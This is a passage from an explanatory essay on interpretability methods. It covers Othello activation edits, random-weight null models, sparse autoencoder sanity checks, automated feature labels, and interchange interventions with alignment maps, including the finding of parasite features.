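Othello is about as favourable a test case as any. The moves determine the whole board, the rules never change, and the network trains on millions of games and nothing else. Tracking the board also improves almost every prediction. A story like Maria's leaves most of the situation unstated, and a language model can predict many of its words without tracking the keys. The Othello experiments show that next-move prediction can produce an internal state that a network uses, but not how often this happens when the training data is ordinary text.

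Researchers have since edited the activations of large language models, but with less complete results. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, edits to described scenes worked for "above" and "below" but rarely for "behind". Qin and colleagues' edits left a model giving contradictory answers about one family, as if a disc on D5 in Othello counted as black along its row and white along its diagonals. The Othello edits changed the legal moves in all directions at once, so they are better evidence of a single shared state.

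Vasson and colleagues' edits to models writing real code also gave weaker results. These failures don't prove that large models lack such states, because a poor choice of direction can also make an edit fail, and the strongest systems of late 2026 might do better than the models studied.

Other edits, such as amplifying Claude's internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, change a model's behaviour dramatically. They don't test whether the model tracks a situation, because no rule specifies what it should say after the edit.

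A comparable test on Maria's story would change the keys' represented location from the bag to the drawer, either with a single edit or by copying activations from a story in which they are in the drawer (an interchange intervention). Researchers would then ask questions that depend on the change, such as where Maria should look, what she has to open, and whether a thief who takes the bag also gets the keys. They would also check that unrelated answers, such as Maria's name, stay the same. Unlike the legal moves in Othello, some answers about the keys depend on facts the story never states, such as whether the bag held a second set.

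## Interpretability methods tried on untrained networks

Before training, a neural network has random weights and has learned nothing about Othello or English, but researchers can still run games or sentences through it and analyse the activations. Li and colleagues tested their flexible Othello probes this way, and the probes made far more mistakes on an untrained network than on the trained one. If the two error rates had been equal, the probes would have given no evidence that training had produced a representation of the board.

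An untrained network is a null model for any method meant to reveal learned content. It has the same architecture as the trained network and receives the same input, so whatever the method finds there must come from the input, the architecture or the method itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) traces the principle to Adebayo and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same when the weights are randomised. They tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to a network's answer, and found that some still looked plausible after they randomised the weights.

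*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper describes a similar test on a BERT network with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some activation patterns correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

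Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove those correlations, but not every such result, because random weights still turn different words into different numbers, and a probe can learn which numbers go with "terrible". Researchers can formally compare a trained network with untrained ones by randomising the weights several times. If the trained network scores higher than all of B random ones, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 random networks are enough for a p-value of 0.048.

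### Turning activations into labelled features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. One explanation is that a network stores more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in the activations. This can work if only a few features are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It takes activations x and computes a strength zⱼ for each of a large number of features, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the activations from the features' directions dⱼ:

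x̂ = c + Σ zⱼdⱼ

Here c is a constant vector. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. Some versions replace the second term with a fixed limit on how many features can be used at once. For "keys" in Maria's story, an autoencoder might strongly activate a feature for household objects, more weakly activate one for plural nouns, and use a few dozen others.

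Nobody tells the autoencoder what its features should mean, and there are too many for people to label by hand. Researchers therefore use language models:

1. A program collects the passages in which a feature is most active.
2. A language model reads them and writes a description, such as "household objects".
3. A language model receives the description and more passages with some words marked. It has to say in which passages the marks show where the feature was active.
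4. The feature's score measures how well those answers separate correct marks from incorrect ones.

A high score means the description predicts when the feature is active. Researchers have often taken high average scores as a sign that an autoencoder has found concepts the network learned.

### The same scores from random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

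| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Initial | Used the weights from before the first training step |
| Randomised | Replaced all weights with noise, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Randomised, except for token vectors | Did the same but kept the trained vectors that represent tokens |
| Noise input | Kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred |

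In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for noise input were close to chance. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations about as well for the randomised versions as for the trained one. The gap between trained and randomised scores was wider in the smallest models.

The features themselves were different. In one randomised network, a feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another responded to "Christian" in "Christian leaders" and in the name Hans Christian Andersen. These features respond to a recurring token, whatever it refers to. They are easy to describe, so they can score well. The descriptions can also make a feature sound more abstract than it is. One feature was active only on the word "small" in its sample passages, but its label began "Adjectives describing size".

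Heap and colleagues measured this difference by calculating the entropy of each feature's activity, which shows how widely it was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise this way. The noise-input version also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. But only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. For example, such a feature might respond to "keys", "drawer" and "lamp" but not to "justice".

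The descriptions of the randomised networks' features may be perfectly accurate. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve structure that is already in the text. Most words are rare, so a passage contains only a few of the many possible ones. Suppose a token's activations are a sum of a few ingredients, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

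Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and in small experiments, random networks with such steps seemed to make their output even easier to describe with a few features. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in the language models.

### Chess networks and one-layer models

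Other comparisons had produced different results. In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. A chess concept also usually depends on several pieces, so an autoencoder can't find it just because the network preserves the identity of each move. These differences make chess a better test than language of whether an autoencoder has found something the network computed.

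Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that automatic scores distinguished trained one-layer language models from random ones. This fits the Pythia results, where the gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models. A score that distinguishes the two in small models may therefore fail to do so in larger ones, where researchers have more features to interpret and more reason to rely on automatic labels.

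### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Randomising the language model tests whether a score depends on what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead.

They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding the right features.

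The researchers then used activations from Gemma 2 2B, whose correct features are unknown. They compared a fully trained autoencoder with three deliberately restricted ones. The table shows results for one common type of autoencoder. "Concept" is the accuracy of predicting a concept, such as a person's profession, from a single feature. "Editing" measures whether swapping features can change one fact in the model's answers without changing related ones, for example placing Paris in Japan while its residents still speak French.

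| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Concept | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near their random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match fully trained autoencoders. They cite scores of 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for the trained autoencoders on automatic labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Their conclusion is slightly too strong, because the baseline scores for concepts and editing come from different baselines. Across the models and layers they tested, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concepts and 20 of 30 on editing.

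The baseline that did best on editing also allows considerable learning. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but it can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions usually have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68, but the similarity with a useful direction could still reach 0.31.

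The baselines with fixed parts are cleaner, and their results for concepts are a more serious problem. With 73,728 features to choose from, an analyst is likely to find one that fits a given concept by chance. If each feature had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of fitting, the chance of at least one fit would be 99.9 per cent.

### Swapping one value between two runs

Researchers often use interchange interventions, which replace a value from one run of a network with the corresponding value from another. Interventions like these might seem to be safer evidence than a label or a score, because an untrained network has no useful computation to intervene on.

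*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm for this has two internal values, one for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does. It answers yes if the two values are equal.

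| Run | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1: K K and P Q | Yes | No | No |
| Input 2: K T and P P | No | Yes | No |
| Input 1, with the first value from input 2 | No | No | Yes |

Both ordinary runs end in "no", but replacing the first value in the first run with the one from the second should produce "yes". To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers run the network on both inputs and copy the activations that supposedly hold the first value from the second run into the first. If the answer changes to "yes", the network has behaved like the algorithm on that pair of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. If they always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

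Knowing which activations to copy is difficult because a network may spread one value over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites the activations as a new list of the same length. They assign some entries of that list to the first value, swap those entries and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. They train φ so that the network's output after each swap matches the algorithm's. The original method allowed only maps that rotate the activations.

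### A map that matches any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any network can match any algorithm for a task under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- Some activations at every layer lead to each possible answer.
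- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on letting the map be as complicated as necessary, so the map itself can carry out the algorithm. Since the activations identify the input exactly, the map can work like a huge lookup table. It can identify the input, write the values the algorithm would compute into the chosen entries, and, after a swap, convert the resulting values into activations that produce the right answer.

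The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover untrained networks, which Sutter and colleagues tested by experiment. On the task with two pairs, a small network with random weights reached more than 80 per cent accuracy with the most complicated map, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. In the trained network, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network stored the two values. With nonlinear maps, the difference between layers disappeared.

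The second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the one that doesn't repeat. Pythia models with random weights matched this algorithm almost perfectly at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect scores throughout training.

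For the two-pair task, the researchers also tried to fit an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer, but no map did much better than guessing. They suspect that their maps were too small. So although the theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, researchers may not be able to find it. The successes on random networks still show that high accuracy with a complicated map can't establish that a network learned an algorithm.

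### Keeping the maps simple

One reply is to allow only linear maps, based on the empirical claim that networks store useful information along straight directions, where later layers can easily read it. The mine/theirs probes for Othello and many other results support this claim. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that has been shown to store a causally important value nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks can store sequences that way.

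Linear maps also gave more plausible results in the experiment with names, where their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. But their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own, so even a linear map may solve part of the task itself. Allowing only linear maps also assumes that the network stores values linearly, which is something researchers want to find out. If the network stores a value nonlinearly, the test may miss it, as linear probes for black and white missed the Othello board.

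*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later found a more direct problem by looking for a rule that English doesn't have. Under this rule, a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, so "The woman next to the counter" would be followed by "are". The researchers found a linear map that made Pythia-1B appear to follow the rule when they swapped activations.

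For example, suppose two of a network's numbers are g and n. The number g is −1 when the subject is "man" and 1 when it is "woman". The network makes the next verb singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. The map rewrites the pair as u = g and v = n − g.

| Run | g | n | u | v | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
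| The woman | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | is |
| The man, with u from the woman | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | are |

In the last row, converting back gives n = u + v = 1, so the verb becomes plural even though the network never uses gender to choose the verb. The map connects a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. The researchers call the result a parasite feature.

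They found the same pattern with a much more plausible algorithm. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and it might do so by recording whether to carry a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, which does need a carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't produce this effect reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map could.

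The two dimensions the map used give reason to doubt that it identified the carry. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and another, at right angles to it, changed the answer by ten. When the researchers deleted both dimensions, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. Other parts of the network may have compensated, so this doesn't prove that the model never uses these dimensions. But it is good evidence that the swap showed how researchers can control the answer, rather than how the model normally computes it.

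### Requiring success on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept that a complicated map can satisfy a minimal definition of implementing an algorithm, because it does let someone control the network. They argue that such a map is often a poor explanation, because people want explanations that predict behaviour in cases they haven't examined. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking whether each pair matches, we would expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too. Likewise, a map that is part of a good explanation should keep working when arrows replace the faces.

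This is a better justification than simplicity alone, because it doesn't assume that the network stores information in any particular form. It also suggested that the maps in the experiment with names depended on particular names instead of a general record of their order. When Sutter and colleagues (2025) trained a map on some names and tested it on others, accuracy was low.

But the new inputs have to differ from the training set in the right way. The maps that succeeded on random networks had also passed a test on new examples, but those examples shared names with the training set. Testing a truth probe on more sentences with the same wording has a similar problem. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which a model compares prices in a different currency, a change that shouldn't matter if the model is using a general method for comparing numbers.

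Even a demanding test of this kind might not expose a parasite feature. A language model's directions for gender and verb number could both apply to nouns absent from the map's training data, so the false connection between them might hold for those nouns too. Researchers would still need to check whether the model normally uses the direction, for example by deleting it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) similarly treats agreement with an algorithm as necessary but insufficient to show that a model implements it.

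### What a success is worth when the analyst has many choices

The autoencoder and alignment-map results have a common cause. An analyst who can choose among thousands of features, or train a map until it gives the desired answer, has many ways to succeed even if the network learned nothing relevant. This raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If a complicated map succeeds on almost every random network, its success on a trained one has a likelihood ratio of about 1, however high its accuracy. Control tasks use random labels to address the same problem for probes.

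The researchers had much less freedom in the Othello edits, because they didn't use the legal moves to choose an edit. Someone who trained a new vector for every position, using the correct moves as the target, could report the same low error rate, but it would be much weaker evidence.

Restricting the analyst's choices too much can make a method miss something real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report the choices they allowed and test the whole procedure, including the search for the best feature or map, on a null model. Testing only the winning feature on a random network would be unfair, because the search selected that feature to fit the trained network.

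Even a fair comparison with random weights is a rather easy test to pass. If a method succeeds only on the trained network, training made a difference, but the network may have learned only which words are common. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests partly trained networks as null models. One of the alignment maps in the experiment with names did worse on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model after 1,000 training steps than at the start. Sutter and colleagues suggest that at that stage the model was mostly predicting common words and ignoring the context. A network like that would be a useful comparison for a claim about Maria's keys, because it has learned something about English but probably can't follow where the keys went.
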